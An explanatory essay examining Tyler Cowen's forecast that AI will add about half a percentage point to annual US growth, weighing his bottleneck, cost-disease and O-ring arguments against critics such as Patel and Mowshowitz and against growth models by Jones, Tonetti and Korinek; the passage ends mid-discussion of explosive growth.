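# Tyler Cowen's argument that AI will add about half a percentage point to annual growth

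## What Cowen predicts and where the half point comes from

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who has run the blog Marginal Revolution since 2003, predicts that artificial intelligence will add about half a percentage point to annual US economic growth. Growth here means the yearly rise in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all goods and services a country produces, adjusted for inflation. US growth is normally about 2% a year, and Cowen expects AI to raise it to about 2.5%.

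Many people who build AI expect far more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) cite Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who says AI could push growth to 10% or 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes of 30% and beyond. Growth of 20% or 30% and up is usually called explosive growth, and no rich country has sustained anything close to it. Anthropic has published scenarios with growth of 2.4% ("modest"), 5.4% ("substantial") and 15.4% ("extreme"), according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Cowen's forecast is almost the same as the modest one, although he shares much of the industry's optimism about what the models will be able to do. He thinks people, institutions and regulation will limit how fast the economy can use them.

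### How Cowen arrived at the number

In an August 2023 Bloomberg column, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2023), Cowen estimated that AI would raise annual growth by a quarter to a half of a percentage point. He called this "my best guess, and I do stress that word guess", and contrasted it with predictions that AI might bring US growth to 30% a year. When he excerpted the column in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), he added that nothing else on the horizon was likely to raise growth more.

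Cowen bases much of his argument on history. British growth in the Industrial Revolution was only about 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, and about 2.4% in its strongest stretch, from 1831 to 1873. Living standards rose so far because growth continued for decades, as people built the railroads and settled the technical standards that each new industry needed. Cowen also points to the development of Korea, China and India, which brought many new researchers and inventors into the world economy. US growth has still been lower lately than it was in the 1960s, and Cowen concludes that extra intelligence does not by itself produce much growth. That conclusion does not strictly follow, since US growth might have slowed even more without those people.

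The column also cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to a world economy of about $100 trillion. A one-time gain of that size, spread over nine years, would add roughly half a point a year to growth. Cowen does not make this calculation, and none of his later statements discussed here includes one that would produce the half-point figure.

By autumn 2024 Cowen was giving a single figure instead of a range. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him on stage at that year's Progress Conference why AI would not bring growth of 20% or more, and published the conversation in January 2025. Cowen answered that AI would add "something like half a percentage point a year", the top of his earlier range. He also said that AI had progressed faster than he expected. That may be why he dropped the lower figure of a quarter point, though he does not say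 so.

He has repeated the half-point estimate several times since. On 3 February 2025, he called it "very much a guess" in a Marginal Revolution post, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). In a January 2026 interview, he gave half a point as his central forecast and a full point as possible, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *Tyler Cowen* (2026). In May 2026, he told an audience at the Sana AI Summit in New York that growth would go from 2% to 2.5%, according to Lichtenberg's *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026). He put the figure at "0.5%, give or take" in *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, an episode of the software company Sana's Strange Loop podcast. The episode dates from about the same time, since Cowen mentions that GPT-5.6 is about to come out. In it, he adds that better business software raised US productivity growth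 by a similar amount in the late 1990s.

So the half point is a judgment about the size of the effect, informed by precedent. It does not follow from Cowen's view that about half the economy will be slow to use AI. Even if that half gained nothing, total growth would rise by more than half a point if the other half sped up by more than one point. Like Cowen, Moll and Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think economic forces will hold growth down, but their baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is 4% to 5% annual growth. Measured from 2%, that is a boost four to six times as large as Cowen's.

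### The nine points

Cowen gives his reasoning most fully in his February 2025 post, which makes nine points. (1) Slow sectors take up a growing share of the economy, which economists call the cost disease. (2) The more productive AI becomes, the more human bottlenecks matter. A bottleneck is an input or step that limits total output however much the others improve; ten times as many good drug ideas will achieve little while regulators approve drugs at the old pace. (3) When people and AI work together, the weakest performer can limit what they all achieve, as in the O-ring model of production, and the humans will soon be the weakest. (4) AI is partly more labor, partly more capital and partly higher total factor productivity (the growth that more labor and capital do not explain), so standard growth models will not give reliable answers about it. (5) New technologies spread slowly, and electricity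 arguably took up to forty years. (6) US growth has stayed remarkably close to 2% through enormous changes, for reasons Cowen admits he cannot model. (7) AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. (8) Market prices do not point to a very rapid transformation. (9) The argument does not depend on pessimism about what AI models can do.

The last point sets Cowen apart from most people who expect modest growth. Cowen writes that his optimism about the technology itself matches the weighted average of what he hears, often from people working in the field. His rule, he told Patel, is to trust AI experts on AI and scholars of diffusion (the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and households) on how long the spread will take. By that rule, most economists are also wrong, because they are "blind and asleep to the promise of strong AI".

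Better models alone therefore do not count against the forecast. The models improved a great deal from late 2024 to mid-2026 and the half-point figure did not change, which is consistent with Cowen's reasoning. He even expects the other limits to matter more as AI gets stronger. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quotes him as saying that the stronger AI is, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you". The possible weak factors he named included energy, regulation, data, human stupidity and sluggish institutions.

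Fast adoption would count against the forecast. Joel Hellermark, the founder of Sana, asked Cowen what would make him raise the boost to two points or more. Cowen said that if he saw all of America's highly inefficient institutions fully committing to AI, "I would update my estimates immediately". He sees no logical barrier to this but thinks it very unlikely. He estimates that government, nonprofits, much of higher education and the worst parts of health care make up 40% to 50% of the economy, and he expects that in many cases startups will have to displace the incumbents, which can take a generation. When Hellermark offered call centers as a counterexample, Cowen agreed that AI would take over far more of that work within ten years, but replied that call centers are a small part of the economy.

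This test is demanding, but outsiders can apply it by checking whether hospitals, universities and government offices are reorganizing around AI. Cowen does not say how much adoption would justify predicting, for example, a one-point boost, so it is hard to know how he would interpret partial adoption.

### What half a point does over time

An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and one growing at 2.5% doubles in 28. If both start at the same size, the second is about 16% larger after 30 years, and the gap keeps widening. Cowen's 2023 column starts with a US income of $80,000 per person, which grows to almost $215,000 after 50 years at 2% and almost $275,000 at 2.5%. In the first year, though, the difference is only $400 per person, which fits Cowen's remark to Patel that "in any given year, we won't so much notice it".

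In the same answer, Cowen said that over 30 to 40 years the half point "will transform the entire world". Compounding alone would produce a large gain in income, but hardly a different world. After 30 years, an extra half point of annual growth would make the American economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been. An economy growing at 2% a year grows that much in about seven and a half years, so Americans would have in year 30 the income they would otherwise have reached in year 37 or 38.

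The two statements are consistent only if GDP growth is a poor measure of how much life changes, as Cowen believes it is. In the February 2025 post he notes that North America has changed beyond recognition since 1600, with remarkably few years in which growth was far from 2%. Lichtenberg reports that Cowen's grandmother, born in 1905, saw cars, airplanes, radio and television arrive in the first fifty years of her life. Ordinary growth already includes technological revolutions. AI could transform the world partly by supplying some of the usual 2% as older sources of growth run down, and partly through new goods such as cures, whose value GDP statistics measure poorly. Someone who accepts 2.5% growth can therefore still think AI is the most important invention in a century.

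### The claim about public debt

Cowen told Sana in the podcast that the extra half point would be enough to fix the problems with the budget deficit. At the Sana summit, he said that with growth at 2.5%, the US national debt of $39 trillion "converges to a manageable level" and does not explode as Greece's did.

Debt matters as a share of GDP, and growth enlarges GDP. If b is that share, r the interest rate on the debt, g the growth rate (both after inflation) and d the yearly deficit before interest as a share of GDP, then next year's share is b(1 + r)/(1 + g) + d. When g is above r, the share settles at a fixed level. When r is at least as high as g and the deficit continues, the share keeps rising. In a purely illustrative case with an interest rate of 1.5% and a deficit before interest of 2% of GDP, growth of 2% leads to a long-run debt of about four times GDP, and growth of 2.5% to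 about twice GDP. If the interest rate is 2% instead, the debt share never settles with 2% growth and heads for about four times GDP with 2.5% growth.

So half a point can make a great difference, but whether the debt is manageable depends on the interest rate and the deficit. Lichtenberg reports no figures for either. Faster growth also brings in more tax revenue, which helps if spending doesn't rise too. An AI boom that pushed up interest rates would make the debt harder to manage.

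Cowen sounded less sure in the January 2026 interview. According to TBPN Digest's summary, he said a full point of extra growth would solve the debt problem, but with half a point the outcome could go either way. His base case then was about six years of roughly 7% inflation over the next ten to fifteen years, which would shrink the real value of the debt. This is hard to reconcile with what he said in May, so the debt claim deserves less weight than the growth forecast.

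### Two meanings of "slow take-off"

The title of Cowen's post uses "take-off", an established term in AI forecasting for the change from AI having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a fast take-off as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

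Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave "slow" a different meaning in 2018. He called take-off slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano was contrasting smooth acceleration with a sudden jump, and smooth acceleration can still be quick. Enough people have misread the term to prompt an essay titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. The table compares the various forecasts, and its last column assumes that each growth rate lasts ten years.

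| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 10 years (start = 1) | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 | Usual US growth |
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.3 | Cowen |
| 4.5% | 16 | 1.6 | Middle of the baseline of Moll and Imas |
| 10% | 7 | 2.6 | Low end of Amodei's range |
| 19% | 4 | 5.7 | Christiano's "slow" take-off (world output) |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | Aschenbrenner |

Cowen uses "slow" in its everyday sense, much as Bostrom did. By contrast, Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, describes the "slow" view among AI forecasters as one in which the world becomes unrecognizable within years of AI automating science. She suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks of AI expect no take-off at all, and think AI will instead sustain 2% growth a while longer or add half a point to it. She links to Cowen's post as an example of this view.

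## Why human bottlenecks might hold growth down, and the objections

Cowen gives several reasons why people and institutions will hold growth down, and critics have objected to each. Most of these reasons are good arguments against a forecast of 20% or 30% annual growth, but they give much less reason to prefer a forecast of 2.5% to one of, say, 4%.

### Slow sectors

Cowen told Patel that government consumption makes up about 18% of the US economy, health care almost 20% and education 6% to 7%, and that nonprofits bring the total to about half. He said the numbers were guesses, though the two largest are close to official figures. Federal agencies put health spending at 17.6% of GDP in 2023, and government consumption and investment at about 17%. But the categories overlap. A public school counts as both government and education, and a nonprofit hospital as both health care and nonprofit.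 Most American education is public, and hospitals and universities make up much of the nonprofit sector, so the total without double counting is probably nearer 40% than 50%.

Either share makes explosive growth hard to reach. The economy's growth rate is the average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by their size. If half the economy stays at 2%, the other half has to grow 38% a year for the total to reach 20%.

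| Growth of the whole economy | Growth needed elsewhere if 50% stays at 2% | Growth needed elsewhere if 40% stays at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3% | 2.8% |
| 4.5% | 7% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 18% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 38% | 32% |

Sectors that are slow to adopt AI cannot alone explain why it would add only half a percentage point to annual growth. Cowen expects AI to spread very quickly in the less regulated parts of the economy, so he needs another reason why even those parts will gain so little.

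In the podcast with Sana, Cowen said that few parts of the economy are free of bottlenecks. Coding is the obvious exception, and he called it an open question how much the rest of the economy can gain from better coding. He also thinks office workers are keeping much of the gain from AI for themselves. A memo that used to take four hours now takes ten minutes, and the worker spends the rest of the time on leisure, which GDP does not count. Most American firms also used AI lightly or not at all, though use was growing rapidly, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026).

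Some of the industries that AI changes most are also small. *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* gives his argument that, however much AI increases media output, the size of the media market, perhaps 2% of world GDP, limits the effect on productivity. These are sensible reasons to expect a slow start, but it is hard to derive a growth estimate from them.

### The cost disease

The table covers a single year. If prices stayed the same and half the economy kept growing 38% a year, that half would make up 82% of the total after five years, and overall growth would climb toward 38%. Cowen instead expects slow sectors to matter more over time because of the cost disease.

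The economist William Baumol described the problem in the 1960s, while investigating why so many orchestras, theaters and opera companies were running out of money. A string quartet still needs four players for the same number of minutes, while workers elsewhere produce more every year, so their employers can pay them more. Workers in jobs without productivity gains still get raises, as AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* explains, because their employers have to compete for the same workers. The quartet therefore becomes more expensive without getting any better. a16z's *Why AC is cheap but AC repair is a luxury* gives the example of a middle-class American family that can lease a new car every two years but has to share a nanny with the neighbors.

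Spending then moves toward whatever has not become cheaper. According to *AI anxiety*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, people want only so much of the cheap things, so they spend more of their income on health care, education and in-person experiences. This lowers measured growth, because GDP statistics weight each sector by what people currently spend on it. If the slow half's share of spending rises to 70% while the rest of the economy still grows 38% a year, total growth falls from 20% to 12.8%.

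Cowen expects this kind of shift. He told Sana that health care could reach 30% to 40% of GDP, and that growth may look low because so many important uses of AI are in the sector with the worst bottlenecks. Moll and Imas list continued high spending on whatever AI automates as one condition for double-digit growth. If a lower price leads people to buy so much more of a good that they spend more on it in total, the slow sectors' share shrinks instead.

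Patel objected that AI removes the cause of the cost disease. Wages rise at the barbershop because workers are scarce and Google can outbid the barber for them. If AI supplies the labor, every barbershop and restaurant can have a thousand times as many workers without taking them from another sector. Cowen replied that the cost disease is one case of a more general problem. If production requires five inputs and only intelligence becomes plentiful, the other four limit output and extra intelligence is worth less.

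Patel is right about wages, and Cowen's reply replaces the wage argument with a broader claim about scarce inputs. That claim holds better in some sectors than in others. A barbershop, for example, needs manual work that robots are not ready to do. Pethokoukis (2026), in *The Robotics Bottleneck*, finds it plausible that humanoid robots are in the very early days of deployment. Customers also wouldn't want a thousand times as many haircuts.

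But software can do much of the work in hospitals, universities and government offices, because it consists of advice, teaching and paperwork rather than physical tasks. For this work, Cowen's argument depends on the institutions being unwilling or unable to change. His best example is that much of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks a reliable supply of clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide one is not scarce. He also invites doubters to attend a university faculty senate meeting to see how institutions resist change.

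### Steps in sequence

Some work has to happen in order, so speeding up the first step does little if the last one is still slow. In Cowen's drug example, approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limits how many new drugs reach patients.

The same logic applies to time. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test and approve. AI that makes discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4, and even instant discovery would leave eight years. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, made a similar argument in comments to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI's progress and economic effects. He added that doctors must learn about a new drug and choose to use it. He thinks people in Silicon Valley overestimate the speed of change because they mainly see coding, where AI works best.

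AI could speed up the later steps too. Patel suggested that AIs would write the best reports the FDA has ever seen. This would help with the paperwork, though patients in a trial would still need time to get better or worse. Choosing better drugs to test could matter more. Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail, so if AI raised the success rate from one in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs. Patients would then get many more treatments even if the regulator worked no faster.

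Cowen answers that ideas need experiments. He doubts that simulation can replace them in most sciences within 20 or 30 years, and he expects millions of people to find work testing the AIs' ideas. He extends the point to pure theory, where he thinks AI will solve many of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions. He thinks the solutions will not raise living standards much until somebody turns them into products, which again depends on testing, regulation and public trust.

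The argument from human bottlenecks is one of Cowen's stronger ones, at least for medicine and anything else that requires long physical tests. It is weaker where the slow step is a rule that a government could change. Cowen writes that approval is the limit "until the FDA gets its act together", and a long queue of promising drugs would give politicians a reason to speed up approval.

### The O-ring argument

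In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. Taylor (2026) writes in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* that the accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of production. In Kremer's model, the quality of each task multiplies the quality of all the others.

Suppose a product requires ten tasks, each done at 90% of perfect quality. Its value is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35% of what it could be. If AI then does nine of the tasks perfectly and a person does the tenth at 0.9, the value rises to 90%. After that, only improving the human task can raise the value further.

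Cowen's version implies smaller gains from AI. In the settings he has in mind, the weakest member alone determines how much the group achieves, as when a basketball team's opponents keep shooting over its weakest defender. By that rule, the product in the earlier example starts at 90%, because its worst task is at 0.9, and stays there when AI perfects the other nine tasks, so AI adds nothing. In Kremer's version, the same improvement makes the product about 2.6 times as valuable before progress stops.

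Kremer's model allows a large gain before output reaches a limit, which exists only because nobody can do a task better than perfectly. If AI can keep making its nine tasks more valuable, for example by designing a much better product, output can keep rising while the human stays the same. Cowen thinks people would waste most of the extra quality. He told his readers they were not smart enough to notice directly how much better a future OpenAI model, o5, would be than o3. He makes an exception for specialized calculations that don't require the machine to work with people.

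Both versions of the argument are much weaker if AI takes over the tenth task. In the example, the product's quality would rise only from 90% to 100%, but the quantity would rise more, because a company could produce as much as its computers and materials allowed without waiting for a person.

Garicano therefore expects a sudden jump when AI becomes autonomous. As long as a lawyer has to check an AI's work for mistakes, the lawyer's time limits the work, and AI makes legal services only a little better. Once an AI lawyer can work alone, that limit disappears. He thinks people could see almost no change for years, and then a major change in one profession. He also expects resistance, and imagines the bar association getting a law passed that requires a lawyer's signature to sell a house.

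When Joel Hellermark of Sana raised this possibility, Cowen agreed that some sectors would run on AI alone, "but not most of the economy for the next 20 or 30 years". He says people will still have to persuade others, do physical work, accept legal liability and deal with politics. Those obstacles are real today, but the 20 or 30 years is a guess, and much of his forecast depends on it. If AI replaced the human step in most office work within ten years, the O-ring argument would apply mainly to physical and political tasks.

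### IQ, wages and population

Cowen also argues that intelligence has never been worth as much as technologists think. In his February 2025 post he called the relationship between IQ and wages "quite modest", and he told Patel that the returns to IQ were "amazingly low". He cited no study in either place. He thinks very successful people have a rare bundle of good qualities, and that intelligence is only one of them.

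Even if Cowen is right about wages, they can understate what a worker contributes, because a brilliant scientist may receive very little of the value of a discovery that others use for free. The data also come from people, whose abilities lie in a narrow range, so they can't be used to predict the effect of a mind that is far outside that range, can work around the clock and exists in a million copies. Cowen anticipates this second objection and answers it with the O-ring argument, so the IQ evidence adds little to his case.

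The bundle argument has another weakness. Patel pointed out that AIs could have the other qualities too, such as conscientiousness, and Cowen said he strongly believed they would be both smart and conscientious. He still went on to give his half-point forecast, but he was then relying almost entirely on regulation, energy and human resistance rather than on the low pay of clever people.

Patel also asked Cowen to think of AI as extra population. He said growth explodes if you put ten times as many people into the economist Charles Jones's growth model, which relies heavily on the number of people available to find new ideas. Cowen replied that the model depends too much on one factor. The effective population of the world economy has increased greatly, he said, while many fields became less innovative, and Renaissance Florence produced its art with about 60,000 people. The economist Phil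 Trammell gives a different reason for caution in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*. Innovators may need a patent or a trade secret to recover their costs, so a shortage of researchers may not be the only thing holding technology back.

These are good reasons to doubt that ten times as many researchers would produce ten times as much innovation. But Cowen was not even sure that doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate. Twice as many workers could build more houses and grow more food without any new ideas, though the extra output would also have to support the extra people. AI workers need chips and electricity but no houses or food, so much more of their output would raise the income of the people already here.

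Patel then asked whether a world with a tenth as many people could have today's economy and technology. Cowen said no, because shrinking can destroy an economy, as it can a company, whereas growing does not bring a proportional gain. That does not really answer the question, because a world that had always had fewer people would never have shrunk. If that world would be much poorer than ours, population must matter a good deal over some range.

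Cowen had a better answer to Patel's charge of inconsistency. Patel asked how advocates of progress could expect large gains from fixing a few institutions and almost none from ten billion brilliant workers. Cowen replied that most inputs have diminishing returns and that extra intelligence has to work through regulation, law and government. If institutions are the bottleneck, improving them should raise growth more than adding to an input that is already plentiful.

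### Energy and public opposition

Energy is another possible limit. Cowen told Patel that new nuclear power might take ten years or more, and would supply only "a smidgen" of what a vast AI workforce would need. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, agreed in a long reply in January 2025 that energy could be a bottleneck, but noted that this implies a lot of growth. AI runs short of electricity only if companies are using an enormous amount of it, and the power plants they build also count toward GDP. Energy shortages could well keep growth below 30%, but they don't easily explain why it would be as low as 2.5%.

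Opposition could stop AI much earlier. Cowen expects it to come mostly from ordinary people who see the benefits but raised their children for a different world, and only partly from those who fear a catastrophe. He said a "massive fight" was coming and that he had no prediction of how it would go. In 2026 he added that smarter AIs would make more people feel resentful and threatened. This would explain why better models might not bring faster growth. But if Cowen cannot predict the outcome, opposition mainly widens the range of possible growth rates, and growth would be higher than he expects if the opponents lost.

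### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz's broader complaint was that Cowen undervalues intelligence. Cowen seemed to him to assume that the world has only so much use for it. Mowshowitz called this the "lump of intelligence" fallacy, after the lump of labor fallacy, the belief that the amount of work is fixed, so any new worker must take someone else's job.

The charge is partly fair. Cowen says the other inputs will become scarce, but he gives little weight to the possibility that intelligence could increase their supply, for instance by designing cheaper power plants or finding ways to run smaller trials. Still, his argument rests on diminishing returns and doesn't assume that the amount of work is fixed. He expects AI to create a huge number of new projects, from rooftop solar power to biological experiments, and thinks people will be too few and too slow to carry them all out. So the two men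 disagree about how quickly the other inputs can grow.

On population, Mowshowitz also asked what would happen if the world had more people, had more of its best people, or got more out of the best people it has, and why AI would not in effect do all three. Cowen's answer is again that the same institutions would hold back these gains. That is plausible for a new drug or a college curriculum, but less convincing for software or for a startup that can serve customers without an older institution's permission.

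He also claimed that Cowen's own expectations imply more growth than Cowen predicts, provided that society allows AI to go ahead. Cowen told Patel, for example, that a drug that might have taken 20 years will come in 10, and imagined the same for "everything that took 20 years". If the whole economy made 20 years of progress in 10, growth would rise from 2% to about 4% a year. That boost of two percentage points is four times what Cowen forecasts. For the boost to be half a point, only about a quarter of the economy's progress could speed up that much.

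Cowen could answer this objection by arguing that developing each drug faster would not permanently raise the number that arrive each year. If laboratories start the same number of drugs each year and each takes ten years less, patients get ten years' worth of drugs early, once, and then the old pace resumes. But he does not make this argument, and his description of AI's effects does sound bigger than half a percentage point of annual growth. Mowshowitz noticed the same mismatch elsewhere in the interview, where Cowen expected quite rapid change in areas other than growth.

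Mowshowitz thought the half-point estimate made sense only in what he called an "AI fizzle", a world in which AI does not get much more capable than it was and superintelligence never arrives. Even then, he thought some of Cowen's statements seemed to assume different futures. He guessed that Cowen had probably raised his estimate a little since the interview, because it was recorded before OpenAI announced o3, but Cowen repeated the same figure the next month.

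Mowshowitz accepts that friction matters, and in *On not feeling the AGI* he worried that a growth model from Epoch AI left out regulatory, legal and social frictions. But he thinks sufficiently capable AI would overcome far more of them than Cowen allows, and he sees no sign that AI progress is stalling. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that capabilities were "advancing scary fast" and that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, though they also might not. If they do arrive, Cowen's forecast will depend even more on his guess that people will stay in the loop across most of the economy for another 20 or 30 years.

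## What economic growth models say

Cowen does not rely on growth models, because AI falls into several categories at once in the standard models of Robert Solow and Paul Romer. Growth models can still show how much his forecast depends on his guess that people will stay in the loop for another 20 or 30 years. In Solow's model, output depends on capital, labor and a level of productivity that rises for reasons the model does not explain. Romer attributed that rise to investment in research, which produces ideas that many people can use at once.

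Cowen has a point about the older models. But economists have since built models in which machines take over tasks from workers, count as capital and help to find new ideas. These models can be badly wrong, but their builders have to state how much of the economy AI affects, how easily it can replace other inputs and how fast it spreads. Cowen's half-point estimate depends on the same assumptions. Without a model, it is hard to tell which of them he would have to change to get two points instead.

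### What a bottleneck does to output

Suppose an economy has two equally important inputs. One is the work that AI can do, in quantity A, and the other is everything else, fixed at 1. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is 0.5. At any value below one, the scarce input limits output. Total output is then:

1 / (0.5/A + 0.5)

A and output both start at 1. If AI raises A tenfold, output rises to 1.82. If A becomes unlimited, the first term falls to zero and output is 2. So even if AI could do half the economy's work in unlimited quantities at no cost, the economy would only double.

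Spending also shifts, as with the cost disease. The tenfold rise cuts the AI-driven input's share of all spending from half to an eleventh, so further improvements matter less. Diane Coyle of the Bennett School of Public Policy gives the real example of electricity generation, which is only about 2% of British GDP, although the economy could not run without it.

The bottleneck limits the level of output, and the growth rate depends on how long the economy takes to reach that level. A doubling over 30 years adds about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, and a doubling over 10 years adds about 7. At Cowen's half a percentage point a year, the doubling would take 139 years. A bottleneck of this size therefore rules out decades of explosive growth, but it produces 2.5% growth only if adoption is extremely slow.

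Stronger bottlenecks would help Cowen's case. Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive the general rule in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* If AI does an unlimited quantity of a set of tasks that now receive a share s of all spending, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution. The table applies the rule to three shares.

| Share of spending that AI takes over | Output if σ = 0.25 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
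|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly all software) | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.26 | 2 | 8 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 and assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, accounts for a third of GDP. Under these assumptions, unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by about 18%.

Charles Jones reached a similar figure in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Taylor, the journal's managing editor, reports on his blog, Conversable Economist, that in Jones's illustration, replacing all cognitive labor would raise GDP by 19%, even if that labor made up half of all inputs. The rule gives 19% when the elasticity is 0.2. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks that automating intelligence could well speed up growth eventually, but that the large gains won't come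 until machines do nearly everything. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but productivity has not risen in proportion.

A gain of 19% spread over 30 years adds about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, close to Cowen's forecast. This is probably the best support for his forecast among the models, but it requires both strong bottlenecks and slow adoption, and it leaves out any extra investment or new ideas that AI brings. Over 10 years, the same gain would add 1.8 points a year. If cognitive work were a third of GDP and the elasticity were 0.5, the gain would be 50%, or about 1.4 points a year over 30 years.

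Economists do not know the elasticity of substitution between inputs well enough to settle whether the bottleneck would limit growth. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) choose 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* and note that published estimates range from below one to above one. If the elasticity is one or above, there is no bottleneck, because unlimited amounts of a single input would make output unlimited too.

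### Weak links over a century

The calculations so far assume that the rest of the economy stays the same. Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might spread over time. In their model, output requires many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply. The switch brings almost no gain, because at that moment people and machines cost the same. The gain comes afterward, as the machines keep improving much faster than people do. The tasks that people still do are weak links that hold back output because other tasks can't easily replace them.

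They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost, even with better machines for the tasks already automated.

For this history, the two economists asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in different years, a method they call their "heroic measurement". According to ChatGPT's answers, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation actually went half as fast, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The general account of weak links could still be right, but the simulated dates would be much less credible.

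For the future, the model adds a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, the machines take over more tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti run two versions:

- If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person is only about 3% above its old trend in 2040 and 13% above it in 2060. Growth takes until 2075 to reach 2.5%.
- If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, when income is about 2.4 times its old trend. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

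In slides from May 2026 with newer numbers, Jones has growth in the fast version at 13% by 2040.

If AI added half a percentage point to annual growth starting now, as Cowen argues, income would be about 18% above trend by 2060. That is a little more than in the slow version and far less than in the fast one. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect reality to be a mix. A mix would probably bring growth above 2.5% well before 2060. However, growth in the fast version starts at 4.2%, about twice the usual US rate, so that version does not describe the recent US economy.

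The slow version has a surprising long run. A single number, Φ, measures how strongly extra output leads to more output through ideas and automation. When Φ is above one, growth explodes even with a constant population. When it is below one, and people's share of the tasks keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero, growth settles at:

Φn / (1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth, which the model sets at 1% a year. In the slow version Φ is 0.95, so growth eventually reaches 19% a year, but getting there takes far longer than a lifetime. If Φ were 0.9, growth would settle at 9%. If people always had to do some of the tasks, growth would eventually fall to a low rate based on how fast people improve at those tasks, about 0.5% a year.

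Such small differences in the assumptions make distant forecasts nearly worthless. They matter much less over Cowen's 30- or 40-year horizon, because the paths in the slow version look the same for about 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do everything.

### Whether the past is a good guide to AI

Dominic Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), accepts the weak-link model as an account of past automation but doubts that it will change many optimists' minds. He was responding to an earlier version of the model, in which AI raised output by 4% by 2040. His most useful criticism is that new ideas in the model improve machines generally, while in practice companies would have a strong incentive to direct research at the tasks that limit their output. If nurses were the scarce input in a hospital, for example, a robot that could do part of a nurse's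 job would be very valuable.

Coey also points out that the model has no separate category for AI ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. He suggests adding digital workers as a third input, which investment could increase much faster than the human population grows. He doubts that estimates based on data from the past 40 years or more still hold when AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

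These are reasonable objections, though Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. The last objection applies less to the computer-based version, which already assumes a sharp break with the past. Research aimed at the weak links could shorten the delay where the obstacle is technical, but it would do less about the obstacles Cowen emphasizes, such as the need for a regulator's approval or a faculty that refuses to change.

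A bolder critic expects the human weak links to disappear soon. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Once robots can do the remaining human tasks, those tasks stop limiting growth, however much they did before, and energy becomes a more likely limit. The logic is sound, but the timing rests largely on extending AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks to physical ones. Success at software is weak evidence that factories will soon produce enough capable robots to staff kindergartens and rewire buildings.

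### How growth could become explosive

In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) explains the case for explosive growth through what has been scarce in each age. Land was scarce before the industrial age. Labor has been scarce since, because people can build more machines but cannot quickly produce more workers. If AI and robots can do the work, companies can produce labor too.

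Today, doubling the number of machines does not double output, because there are not enough people to run them. The argument is that if machines can run themselves, doubling them can double output, as long as land, energy and materials keep up.

The next step is reproduction, in which machines produce output and people reinvest part of it in more machines. This alone does not make growth explosive. With Jones and Tonetti's starting values, the economy invests 20% of its output and has capital worth two and a half years of output. Investment then adds 8% to the capital stock each year and 5% of the stock wears out, so the stock grows by 3%. To reach 30% growth at the same ratio of capital to output, the economy would have to invest seven eighths of its output.

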